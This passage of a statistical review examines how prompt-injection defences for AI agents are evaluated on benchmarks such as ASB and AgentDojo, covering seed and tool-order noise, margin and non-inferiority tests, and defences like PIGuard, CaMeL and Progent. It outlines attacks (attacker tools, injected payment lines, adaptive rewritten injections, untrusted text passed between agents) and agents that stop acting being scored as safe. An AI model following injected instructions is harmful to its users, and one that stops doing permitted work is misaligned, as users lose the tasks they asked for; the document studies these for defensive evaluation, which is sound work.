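| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 | −0.8 |
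| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 | −2.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 17% of the verdicts differed between the two most different seeds. The overall rates changed much less because most of the differences cancelled out. Two of Gemma-3-27B's runs had the same attack success rate, 8.2%, but their verdicts differed on 28 cases, 14 in each direction.

The seed affected verdicts only through the tool order. Bounite and Iklassov made 20,770 comparisons, each of one case under two seeds, and the verdicts differed in 1,313 of them. In 5,439 of the comparisons, both seeds produced the same tool order. If order were irrelevant, about 344 of these would have had different verdicts, but none did.

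Repeated runs of ASB with a fixed seed therefore give identical results on such a server, even though another seed could shift the attack success rate by several points. Commercial models also vary from run to run. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 13.8% of its verdicts between identical runs, which is too much variation to isolate the effect of the seed.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Across ten identical runs of 150 function-calling tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's result changed on only one task. But when the paper compared pairs of prompts that worded the same request slightly differently, between 7 and 26 of 750 results differed. Its estimate that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning is wrong, because it divides the standard deviation of single-task differences by the standard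 deviation of differences in the whole score.

### Why sorting the tools does not solve the problem

Sorting the tool list alphabetically makes the order independent of the seed, but it favours the attacker. All 400 attacker tools in ASB have names that start with a capital letter, such as DiagnosisManipulation, while the ordinary tools have lowercase names. Computers usually sort capital letters before lowercase ones, so the attacker's tool always comes first, or last if the order is reversed.

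Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 193 cases with the sorted tool list and 118 with the reversed one. The verdict differed in 93 cases, and in 84 of those the attack succeeded only with the sorted list. The difference was still significant when Bounite and Iklassov treated the ten scenarios, rather than the cases, as the independent units (adjusted p = 0.027). Tool order also affects comparisons between agents. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B is 0.4 points with the reversed list and 12.6 points with the sorted one.

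Many models prefer whichever tool comes first. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), two small OpenAI models picked the first of two identical tools about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first only 21% of the time, so no fixed order is neutral for every model. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose among equivalent tools, controls for this by running each query five times and rotating the list.

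When attackers can choose where their tool appears, the relevant attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B is 48.2%, measured with the tool first. When they can't, the average over random positions, 38.1%, is more informative.

### The margin test

At one seed, the sandwich defence lowered attack success against Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points. At another, it lowered it by 1.8 points.

Bounite and Iklassov's margin test asks how far such an effect could move. Between the two seeds, 59 of the undefended agent's 400 verdicts changed, and so did 44 of the defended agent's. Each changed verdict moves an attack success rate by 1/400. The effect of the defence is the difference between two rates, so it can move by at most

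(59 + 44) / 400 = 25.8 points.

It moves that far only if every changed verdict shifts it in the same direction. An effect larger than this margin keeps its sign at any other seed that changes no more verdicts than these two did. Under the test, an effect counts as the defence's only if it exceeds the margin at both seeds. The sandwich defence's effects of 4.5 and 1.8 points are far below the margin.

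Changes caused by the seed usually cancel out, so the typical shift is much smaller than the margin. If each of the 103 changed verdicts were equally likely to raise or lower the effect, the typical shift would be √103/400, or 2.5 points. The two estimates for the sandwich defence differ by 2.7 points.

The exact McNemar test already treats such changes as chance disagreements. When Bounite and Iklassov compared undefended agents with themselves at different seeds, the test gave a false positive in 3 of 52 pairs, close to the expected 5%. But it doesn't protect against a sorting rule that pushes nearly every change in one direction, or against a researcher who tries several seeds and reports the best one. With Llama-3.1-8B, that researcher could produce a 5-point fall in attack success without any defence.

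### Averaging over random orders

Measuring small effects requires a different method. Bounite and Iklassov shuffled the tools separately for each case, using a random number called a key. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed no longer changed any of the seven agents' verdicts. Changing the key still changed 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average, but researchers can draw many keys at random and average the results.

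If an attack succeeds with probability p under a random order, its verdict has variance p(1 − p), and two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance is therefore half the disagreement rate. If the cases vary independently, the variance of the attack success rate over 400 cases and K keys is

0.136 / (2 × 400 × K).

That gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for one key and 0.5 points for eight.

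To test a defence, they run the defended agent under six keys and the undefended agent under six others. If the defence has no effect, the labels "defended" and "undefended" are arbitrary. There are 924 ways to divide twelve runs into two groups of six, and the p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

They measured the power of this test by planting effects of known size. They randomly split twelve runs of the undefended Llama-3.1-8B into two groups of six and made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group. The table shows how often each test found the effect in 2,000 repetitions.

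| Planted effect | Average over six keys per agent | McNemar test, one run per agent | Margin test, six keys per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 21.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% | 0% |
| 5 points | 100% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Much of averaging's advantage over the McNemar test comes from using six times as many runs. The standard error of the difference falls from about 1.8 points to 0.8. All the repetitions reuse the same twelve runs, so the percentages are only a rough guide to power in a new study.

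Using the same keys for both agents removes more noise, because each case then has the same tool order with and without the defence. Bounite and Iklassov used this design for a final test of the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, with eight new keys and an analysis fixed in advance. The defence lowered attack success under all eight keys, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and 4.8 on average (adjusted p = 0.016). The usual 95% interval for eight paired differences is about 4.1 to 5.5 points. This interval applies to these 400 cases, and a claim about new attacks would need a wider one because the cases share only ten scenarios.

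### Eighteen comparisons and the cost of caution

Bounite and Iklassov applied the margin test to all three defences on six of the agents, and five of the eighteen effects passed. The table shows those five, along with two results for the sandwich defence that did not pass.

| Agent and defence | Change in attack success at two seeds (points) | Margin (points) | Passed | Stopped attacks with no tool call | Task success, without and with defence |
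|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | yes | 69% | 2.3%, 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructional prevention | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | yes | 35% | 50.5%, 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, instructional prevention | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | yes | 54% | 33.5%, 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | yes | 58% | 33.5%, 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | yes | 14% | 8.0%, 13.5% |
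| Qwen3-32B, sandwich | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | no | 0% | 27.5%, 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sandwich | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | no | 0% | 50.5%, 54.8% |

Delimiters made Qwen3.5-9B less vulnerable and Qwen3-8B much more vulnerable, so a result for one model may not even predict the direction of the effect on another.

The margin test also rejects what may be the study's best result. The sandwich defence lowered attack success against Qwen3-32B by 16 to 18.5 points, with no loss of task success. Without the defence, the attack success rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. The result fails the test because 84 verdicts changed between seeds, and the test allows for the possibility that all 84 changed against the defence. If they changed at random, the typical shift would be 2.3 points, so the defence very probably works on these cases.

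The margin test is a poor default for researchers who can run their own comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, it missed a planted 10-point effect every time, although it detected 99.2% of planted 5-point effects on the more stable Qwen3.5-9B. It is more useful for checking results when someone else chose the seed or tool order. Averaging is better for planned studies, but a comparison with eight keys per agent takes 8 to 38 GPU-hours on Bounite and Iklassov's hardware.

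### Safety gains from agents that stop acting

In the four significant falls in attack success, the agent made no tool calls in 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks. ASB counts an attack as stopped if the agent doesn't call the attacker's tool, so an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

With instructional prevention, Mistral-Nemo-12B called a tool in 40.8% of cases, down from 94.6% without it. In 76 of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped, the agent wrote a plan at each step without carrying it out. Among the cases in which the agent still acted, attack success fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, so the defence probably did more than make the agent passive. This comparison is imperfect because the cases in which the agent stopped acting may differ from the rest.

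With delimiters on Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate fell entirely because the agent acted less often. It called a tool in 44.2% of cases, down from 80.8%. When it did act, attacks succeeded about as often as before (26.0% with delimiters and 24.5% without).

Inactivity can also look like a trade-off, because an agent that does nothing fails both the attacker's task and the user's. On Llama-3.1-8B, instructional prevention lowered attack success by more than 20 points and task success by 33.5 points. Both drops may come partly from the same failure to act, which a developer might fix with a clearer prompt while keeping the protection.

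ASB's measure of task success makes safety and capability harder to separate. It checks only whether the agent called the required tools, so an agent can score perfectly by calling every ordinary tool. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections*, calling the attacker's tool sets the task score to zero, even if the agent also completes the task. A defence that stops attacks can therefore raise measured task success without making the agent more capable. ASB also has only 50 different user tasks, so its 400 cases provide much less evidence about capability than 400 different tasks would.

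*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) recommends measuring task completion during attacks, to tell whether a defence blocks the attack or stops the agent from working. Shaw first gives each model ten trivial tool-use tasks. One small coding model failed all ten, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable instead of counting its low attack success rate as safety. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, similarly labels a trial inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning.

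### Failed requests scored as stopped attacks

ASB scores every attack as either successful or stopped, so it also counts technical failures as stopped attacks. Its software sends two opening system messages, a format that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B do not accept. Bounite and Iklassov accidentally ran the unmodified software four times with these models. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, and ASB reported an attack success rate of 0%.

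Partial failures are harder to notice. With the delimiter defence, the server rejected 64 to 71 of Mistral-Nemo-12B's 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. ASB's measured attack success rate was 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without, so the defence appeared to have no effect. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success rose from 30.3% without delimiters to 35.6% with them. Excluding the rejected cases can also introduce bias, since they may differ from the rest. In the run with 71 rejections, the true rate over all 400 cases could be from 30.0% to 47.8%, depending on how many of the rejected attacks would have succeeded.

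Scoring errors can also exaggerate the danger. Shaw audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 injections never reached the agent, yet every case counted as an attack. The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. When Shaw rescored 258 attack runs according to what the agent did with the tool, attack success fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. A defence that stopped the agent from using that tool for ordinary work would have appeared to prevent attacks that had never succeeded.

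## Other defences tested on AgentDojo

PIGuard is a small classifier trained to detect prompt injections. Unlike StruQ and SecAlign, it leaves the agent's model unchanged. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, a program split all tool output into sentences and deleted the ones PIGuard flagged before the agent read the rest.

### PIGuard

With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent's model, PIGuard lowered task success without attacks from 89.5% (51 of 57 user tasks) to 54.4% (31 of 57), a loss large enough to establish with one run. The 95% interval for the 35-point loss is 19 to 49 points, even if the two agents' results are treated as coming from separate tasks. The undefended agent failed six tasks, so the evidence for a loss is weakest if the defended agent solved all six and failed 26 that the undefended agent solved. Even then, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.0005.

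The safety gain on this model is harder to judge. AgentDojo's standard attack, which always uses the same wording, succeeded in under 10% of cases without a defence and in none with PIGuard. *AutoDojo* also tests an adaptive attack, in which a language model rewrites the injection over six rounds based on how often earlier versions worked. This attack succeeded in 8.2% of cases against PIGuard, more often than the standard attack did with no defence.

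The results for GPT-4o-mini are clearer. PIGuard lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 52.4% to 28.0% over 389 cases. Clustering by user task might double the usual margin of error to about 13 points, but the reduction would still be above zero. The agent also completed 13 fewer tasks with PIGuard, a loss of 22.8 points with an interval of 5 to 39, so the trade-off claim holds for both the safety gain and the capability loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed 13 fewer tasks with PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded in only seven cases without PIGuard and three with it, which does not demonstrate a safety gain.

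The loss also depends on the type of task. For the five models with results for each suite, PIGuard caused no net loss in Banking, and two models solved more Banking tasks with it. With PIGuard, the models solved 5 to 11 fewer of the 21 Slack tasks and 8 to 15 fewer of the 20 Travel tasks. A developer of a banking agent would learn little from the overall loss of 23 to 44 points, although 16 tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss in Banking.

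### A small loss after preference training

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, even when later text conflicts with it. They first trained the model to imitate good answers, then used preference training, the method SecAlign uses.

On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, the second stage lowered task success during attacks from 31.82% to 28.18% and attack success from 0.91% to 0.00%. Mu and colleagues write that it "trades a small regression in utility for a small increase in security". Every percentage they give for AgentDojo is a multiple of 1/330, which implies that, out of 330 cases, completed tasks fell from 105 to 93 and successful attacks from 3 to 0.

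The drop in successful attacks after preference training cannot be statistically significant. Three attacks succeeded before the training and none after it, so there are exactly three discordant cases, all in the same direction, and the p-value is 0.25. Zero successes in 330 independent cases are also consistent with a true rate of up to 0.9%, the rate measured before preference training. The published table gives no confidence interval for the zero.

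Task success fell by 12 cases, or 3.6 points, with an unpaired interval from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 11. A paired test would be significant only if the preference-trained model completed nine or fewer of the cases that the earlier version failed. The two versions would then disagree on at most 30 of the 330 cases, or 9%, whereas Wang's rule of thumb suggests about 20%. At 20% disagreement, detecting a loss this small would take nearly 1,200 independent tasks. The 330 cases reuse at most 97 user tasks, so the design effect weakens the evidence further.

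The claim also compares two defended agents. The original Llama model completed 82 cases, and 14 attacks succeeded against it. The final version completed 11 more cases and stopped all 14 attacks, so these results show no trade-off for the training as a whole.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its cost

CaMeL restricts what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise injections. A team that included two of AgentDojo's developers introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the contents of emails, files or web pages. It writes a Python program that sets out in advance which tools the agent will call. A quarantined model reads this untrusted content, for example to find the amount on a bill, but cannot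 call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against security policies.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has added a line to the bill requesting a second payment. The program contains only one payment, so the added line cannot cause another. The attacker could still replace the account number on the bill. A policy against paying accounts named in untrusted files would stop that, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill.

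CaMeL's design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call. If the interpreter works correctly, this holds for all injections, including those nobody has tested. Tests can still find software faults and attacks outside the guarantee's scope. Peters-Gill and colleagues found one such attack when they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each running CaMeL without security policies. One agent could pass untrusted text to another, which treated it as a user's instruction. Attacks succeeded in five of 949 cases with GPT-4.1 and four with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none after the researchers separated data from instructions in messages between agents.

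Unlike the original margins from Debenedetti and colleagues, their margins for undefended task success correctly use a sample size of 97 tasks, giving 88.7% plus or minus 6.3 points for GPT-5.5, for example. Their intervals for attack success, however, treat all 949 cases as independent. GPT-4.1's undefended attack success rate is 36.1%, with a stated margin of about 3 points. If results within each user task had a correlation of 0.5, that margin would be nearly 8 points. The fall from 36.1% to 0.5% is far larger than either margin.

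No such guarantee covers the loss of task success, so it has to be measured. The table shows the results of *AutoDojo*'s single run of CaMeL on each of five models, without attacks. The suite columns give the number of tasks solved without CaMeL, then with it.

| Model | All 57 tasks | Loss (points) | 95% interval | Banking (16) | Slack (21) | Travel (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38, 15 | 40.4 | 22 to 55 | 9, 7 | 16, 6 | 13, 2 |
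| GPT-5.4-mini | 44, 30 | 24.6 | 7 to 40 | 10, 7 | 20, 9 | 14, 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36, 16 | 35.1 | 17 to 50 | 7, 6 | 17, 5 | 12, 5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 51, 22 | 50.9 | 34 to 64 | 15, 6 | 20, 4 | 16, 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40, 23 | 29.8 | 12 to 45 | 9, 7 | 20, 5 | 11, 11 |

All five losses would be significant in a paired test, whatever the task-by-task results were. With CaMeL, the standard attack's successes fell from 228 to 0 of 389 cases on GPT-4o-mini, from 196 to 1 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 88 to 3 on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one attack succeeded with CaMeL and one without it, so the model completed 17 fewer tasks with no measured gain in security.

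Most of the drop in solved tasks under CaMeL came from Slack, while most of the drop under PIGuard came from Travel. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent solved 14 Travel tasks under CaMeL and 3 under PIGuard, but only 7 Banking tasks under CaMeL and 13 under PIGuard. Which defence reduces capability more therefore depends on what the agent is used for.

*AutoDojo* gives no confidence intervals, explaining that it reports only gaps large enough to pass a statistical test. But it states that CaMeL had the largest loss of any defence on four of the five models. On three of those four, the next-worst defence solved only three or four more tasks than CaMeL, fewer than the six needed for significance in an exact test.

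Part of CaMeL's loss of capability depends on how well the model writes programs and how well the tools are documented. The privileged model has to write code that handles each tool's output without access to that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results. Better documentation or a model that programs better could reduce the loss without weakening the security guarantee.

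### Four defences rerun on fifteen models

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reran CaMeL and three other defences on 15 openly available models, most of them small. It ran each combination of model and defence once on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 949 attack cases, at temperature 0.

In all four defences, a language model writes something that ordinary code then enforces. In CaMeL, the model writes a program. In Progent, it writes a policy stating which tool calls are allowed, and updates it as the agent works. In IPIGuard, the model plans a graph of tool calls before it reads any results, and in DRIFT it plans a sequence of calls with a checklist for their parameters.

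Xu and colleagues also tested their own defence, CapLite, which derives its rules from the tool descriptions. It finalises the list of state-changing actions before it reads any tool output, and it allows a payment or message only if the user's request states details such as the recipient and amount.

Without a defence, the models solved 59.4% of the ordinary tasks on average, and 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The attack counts exclude one Travel goal that requires no tool call.

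| Defence | Average loss (points) | Smallest and largest loss | Models that solved fewer tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 15.6 | 4.1, 53.6 | 15 of 15 | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 19.2 | −5.2, 56.7 | 11 of 15 | 435 |
| DRIFT | 23.7 | −6.2, 70.1 | 13 of 15 | 214 |
| CapLite | 31.3 | 6.2, 66.0 | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 34.5 | 7.2, 66.0 | 15 of 15 | 20 |

Progent, CapLite and CaMeL reduced task success on every model, but by very different amounts. The standard deviation of CaMeL's loss across models is 21 points, while sampling error with 97 tasks would account for only about 5. Some of this spread is unavoidable, because a model that solves 17 tasks without a defence can lose at most 17. Still, even a precise measurement of the loss on one model poorly predicts the loss on another.

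Averages can also hide how poorly a defence works on some models. With DRIFT, four models solved fewer than 10% of tasks. One of them, Granite-4.2-8B, went from 73 solved tasks to 5. Without those four models, DRIFT's average loss is 13.3 points instead of 23.7. They are also the only models on which no attack succeeded against DRIFT, and Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of successful attacks to inaction.

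Progent solved at least as many tasks as CaMeL on all 15 models, and more on each of the five in *AutoDojo*. The ranking of IPIGuard and DRIFT depends on the model. With Qwen3.5-4B, IPIGuard solved 38 tasks and DRIFT solved 74, while with Gemma-4-12B, IPIGuard solved 73 and DRIFT solved 52. Both differences would be statistically significant whichever tasks made up these totals.

Progent's loss varies between studies too. In *AutoDojo*, agents using it lost only two to six of the 57 tasks, or 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the policies there, whereas Xu and colleagues had each agent's own model write them. The loss also depends on the tasks. On the 60 tasks of AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work, Progent reduced the number of solved tasks from 28 to 4 with GPT-4o-mini and from 22 to 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same models had lost only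 two and three tasks on AgentDojo.

CaMeL's losses in these reruns come partly from programs that could not run. This happened in more than 15% of attempts on eight of the models, and in 68% on Granite-4.2-8B, which returned no code at all in those attempts. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models do not write better programs or policies, because no failure rate correlated significantly with capability. With 15 models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.52 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate trend. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses on stronger models. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL lost 21.6 points on average across five models and 13.4 points on the two strongest.

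CapLite's design prevented any attack from succeeding, and CaMeL's protection also comes from its design. CapLite's task loss depends partly on a scoring rule. When CapLite could not find a required detail in the user's request, it asked the user to confirm, and the test counted this as a failure. These confirmation requests were the main cause of 84 failures in 1,455 attempts. Counting all 84 as successes would reduce the average loss by 5.8 points.

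A defence can also fail to improve safety on a particular model. With Llama-3.1-8B, 33 of 929 attacks succeeded without a defence and 71 succeeded with IPIGuard. Because the attacks are clustered by user task, it is uncertain whether the increase is real, but there is no sign that IPIGuard improved safety.

### Which of these claims hold

The table shows separate assessments of the two halves of each claim. The intervals for single models are calculated as if the two agents had attempted separate tasks. Those for the 15-model averages are calculated as if the models were a random sample, but eight belong to the Qwen family, so the intervals are too narrow. They also leave out the uncertainty from using the same 97 tasks throughout. Only Xu and colleagues say they have released the task-by-task results needed for a paired test.

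| Defence and model | Tasks and runs | Loss (points) | 95% interval | Task loss | Safety gain | Task-by-task results released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 57 tasks, 1 run | 35.1 | 19 to 49 | holds | cannot be judged | no |
| PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini | 57 tasks, 1 run | 22.8 | 5 to 39 | holds | holds | no |
| Preference training, Llama 3.1 8B | 330 attack cases | 3.6 | −3 to 11 | not established | not established | no |
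| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 57 tasks, 1 run | 40.4 | 22 to 55 | holds | holds | no |
| CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 tasks, 1 run | 29.8 | 12 to 45 | holds | not established | no |
| Progent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 tasks, 1 run | 7.0 | −10 to 24 | not established | not established | no |
| CaMeL, 15 models | 97 tasks, 1 run per model | 34.5 | 23 to 46 | holds | holds | yes |
| Progent, 15 models | 97 tasks, 1 run per model | 15.6 | 8 to 23 | holds | holds | yes |
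| IPIGuard, 15 models | 97 tasks, 1 run per model | 19.2 | 7 to 32 | holds on average | holds on average | yes |
| DRIFT, 15 models | 97 tasks, 1 run per model | 23.7 | 11 to 36 | holds on average | holds | yes |

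## Claims that a defence costs nothing

A loss that is "not established" may still be large. The interval for Progent on Claude Haiku 4.5 runs from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 24, so 57 tasks are too few to distinguish a harmless defence from one that lowers the agent's success rate by 24 points. A claim that a defence causes no loss needs its own evidence, which a p-value above 0.05 does not provide.

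Small studies will usually find no significant loss, even when a defence does reduce capability. Suppose a defence turns success into failure on 15% of tasks and failure into success on 5%, a true loss of 10 percentage points. With 20 tasks, the exact McNemar test would find a significant loss only about 3% of the time. It is therefore a mistake to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no loss. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform almost as well as the originals, rules this out in its registered plan: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

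Overlapping error bars can mislead in the same way. When Sharma and colleagues scored four defences on the unnecessary actions they would allow, every interval overlapped every other. With 97 tasks, they could not rank the defences, which may still differ considerably.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test assumes that the defence causes an unacceptable loss unless the data rule that out. Before seeing results, researchers fix a margin M, the largest loss they would accept. They then calculate an upper confidence bound on the loss, and the defence passes only if the bound is below M. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, a defence whose true loss equals M passes 5% of the time. As *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out, passing is a decision with a controlled error rate, not proof that the true loss is below M.

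Suppose the defended and undefended agents each solve 78 of 97 tasks, and each solves 10 that the other fails. The observed loss is zero and the p-value is 1. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the upper bound on the loss is 1.645 × 4.6, or 7.6 points. The defence therefore passes if the margin is 10 points but fails if it is 5.

The sample size follows from the paired standard error given earlier, which is √(d/n) when the true loss is zero and a share d of the tasks is discordant. For 80% power, the margin must be 1.645 + 0.84 of these standard errors, which gives

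n = 6.18d / M².

The table gives the number of tasks, rounded up. The last column shows the minimum when the two agents get the same result on every task.

| Margin | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 | No task differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 124 | 186 | 29 |
| 5 points | 248 | 495 | 742 | 59 |
| 2 points | 1,545 | 3,090 | 4,635 | 149 |

The last column uses Sethi's bound for agents that never disagree. A benchmark with fewer than 29 tasks cannot rule out a 10-point loss, even if the two agents agree on every task.

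AgentDojo's 97 tasks are too few to test most useful margins. If d = 0.2, a defence with no true loss would pass a test with a 10-point margin 71% of the time and one with a 5-point margin 29% of the time.

The formula gives too few tasks for a defence that causes a small loss. If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 5, only 3 points separate them, and the number of tasks needed rises from 495 to about 1,370. A stricter error rate also adds tasks. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which raises every figure for d = 0.1 to 0.3 by about 27%.

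Agent runs sometimes crash, which leaves one half of a pair missing. Medical trials have the same problem, and *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for handling it based on the difference in success rates.

### Justifying a margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. For a defence, that depends on how much it protects users. Suppose an agent is attacked in one task out of 1,000, the defence lowers attack success by 40 percentage points, and a successful attack does as much harm as 100 failed tasks. On average, the defence prevents as much harm as 0.001 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.04 failures per task. A drop in task success of more than 4 points would outweigh this protection, so the margin should be at most 4 points.

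If attacks are ten times rarer, the limit falls to 0.4 points, and ruling out a loss of that size would take about 77,000 tasks at d = 0.2. For an agent that is rarely attacked, no practical benchmark could show that the defence is worth having on average.

Papers in other fields justify their margins differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48, and it repeated the test at 3 and 7 points. That is reasonable for choosing a model, but a loss can be small next to CaMeL's 35 points and still outweigh the protection. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses a rule from drug trials that a new treatment must keep at least half the benefit of an established one. This rule suits safety measurements. If an existing defence lowers attack success by 40 points, a replacement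 would have to lower it by at least 20.

Basing the margin on noise is harder to defend. *Operon-S1* (2026), a study of a controller for biomedical agents, sets it at 1.25 times the standard deviation between runs when the baseline has five runs. Under that rule, the margin is 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, using the median noise, and 4.3 on AgentDojo, using the rough estimate. The noisier benchmark gets the more lenient test, though noise doesn't affect how much loss users can tolerate. *ETA* (2026), which tests a change to the loop that runs an agent, uses the largest difference among comparisons that should show no effect, so adding more of those comparisons can widen the margin but never narrow it.

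A margin is only valid as a test if researchers choose it before they know the results, but they can also report the smallest margin that their data would support. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does both. Its margin was 5 points in either direction, and one system met it. Another comparison would have needed a margin of 7 points, so the paper describes that result as near-parity instead of a match. Because the paper reports this figure, readers can apply their own tolerance.

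### A defence that reads internal states

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports a non-inferiority test of a defence on AgentDojo. The defence reads the residual stream, the internal numbers that a language model passes from layer to layer. Before each tool call, a linear formula scores these numbers for signs that the agent is about to do something unauthorised. If the score is too high, the defence makes the model write that turn again while shifting the model's internal state in a direction associated with permitted actions.

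At first, the formula failed on prompt injections. Fayyazi and colleagues had trained it on tasks where the agent could identify an action as forbidden, but AgentDojo's standard attack is signed in the user's name, and the agents treated it as genuine. The researchers then refitted the formula on 29 of the 97 user tasks and tested the defence on the other 68.

With Gemma-4, attack success fell from 11.7% to 5.7% over 664 cases. If results within a user task have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on that 6-point fall is about 4.4 points, so the data still support a safety gain. When there were no attacks, the agent's success rate was 0.637 with or without the defence, over 204 episodes. The lower bound on the change was −0.02, well above the non-inferiority margin of −0.10.

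Each of the 68 tasks had three episodes. Fayyazi and colleagues cluster other intervals by scenario but do not specify whether this bound accounts for the repeated episodes. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, also has three runs per task. It averages them and resamples whole tasks.

The 10-point claim holds either way. If the bound treats all 204 episodes as independent, it implies that the two agents disagreed on only four to eight of them. Correlation between the three runs of each task could increase the standard error by a factor of at most √3, which would raise the bound from 2 points to about 3.5. The normal approximation is rough with so few disagreements, so an exact check is useful. In the worst pattern, where the defended agent lost one task in all three runs and gained another in all three, the exact 95% limit on the share of tasks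 lost would be 6.8%. That is below 10 points, but a 5-point margin would hold only under the less cautious calculations.

The discordant share was 2% to 4%, far below the 20% that the planning examples assume, which is why 68 tasks were enough. At d = 0.03, a 5-point margin needs only about 75 tasks. One likely cause of the low share is that the defence seldom acts, since it fired on 2.8% of Gemma-4's actions even with the attack cases included. In their other experiments, Fayyazi and colleagues also gave both agents the same random seed, which keeps them on the same path until the defence acts.

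The 10-point margin was so wide that the defended agent could still have passed if it had failed 14 more episodes and gained none, a loss of 7 points. Fayyazi and colleagues set a 5-point margin on their own benchmark of authorised and unauthorised actions, and several versions of the defence did not meet it. With Qwen3.8, the share of turns that advanced authorised work fell from 84% to 80%. The defence failed because the interval around that 4-point drop extended beyond 5 points.

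One of these failures led to a better design. When the defence screened every action, Gemma-4's completion of authorised tasks fell from 100% to 94%. The researchers then sent repeated alarms to an approver instead of rewriting the turn each time. Completion returned to 100%, and all four models passed.

### Fifteen tau-bench tasks

*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) tested a guard that learns from failed tool calls and blocks similar calls in later tasks. The agents worked on the first 15 of the 115 retail tasks in tau-bench. With the guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight tasks instead of seven, and Claude Haiku 3 solved one instead of three.

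Neither change means much. Only two of Haiku's tasks were discordant, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.5. The researchers had also set a 10-point non-inferiority margin in advance, and four of the six variants failed it. They attribute all four failures to intervals wider than the margin, not to evidence of harm. Two variants of the same Haiku configuration moved in opposite directions, each by 13.3 points, or two tasks out of 15. Anyone who had run only one of them could have reported a large loss or a large gain.

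The same caution applies to the two variants that passed. A bootstrap only resamples observed results, so a variant that lost no tasks would pass automatically. But even if the agents had agreed on all 15 tasks, the true share of tasks lost could be as high as 18%.

Averaged over all six variants, task success was the same with and without the guard, with an interval for the difference from −8.9 to +10.0 points. Shihab and colleagues are right to call the question unresolved, even though the lower end is just inside the 10-point margin and could have been used to claim that the guard does not reduce task success. The average combines two models and variants that moved in opposite directions, and the interval is based on only 15 tasks. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that resampling clusters does not make up for having very few of them.

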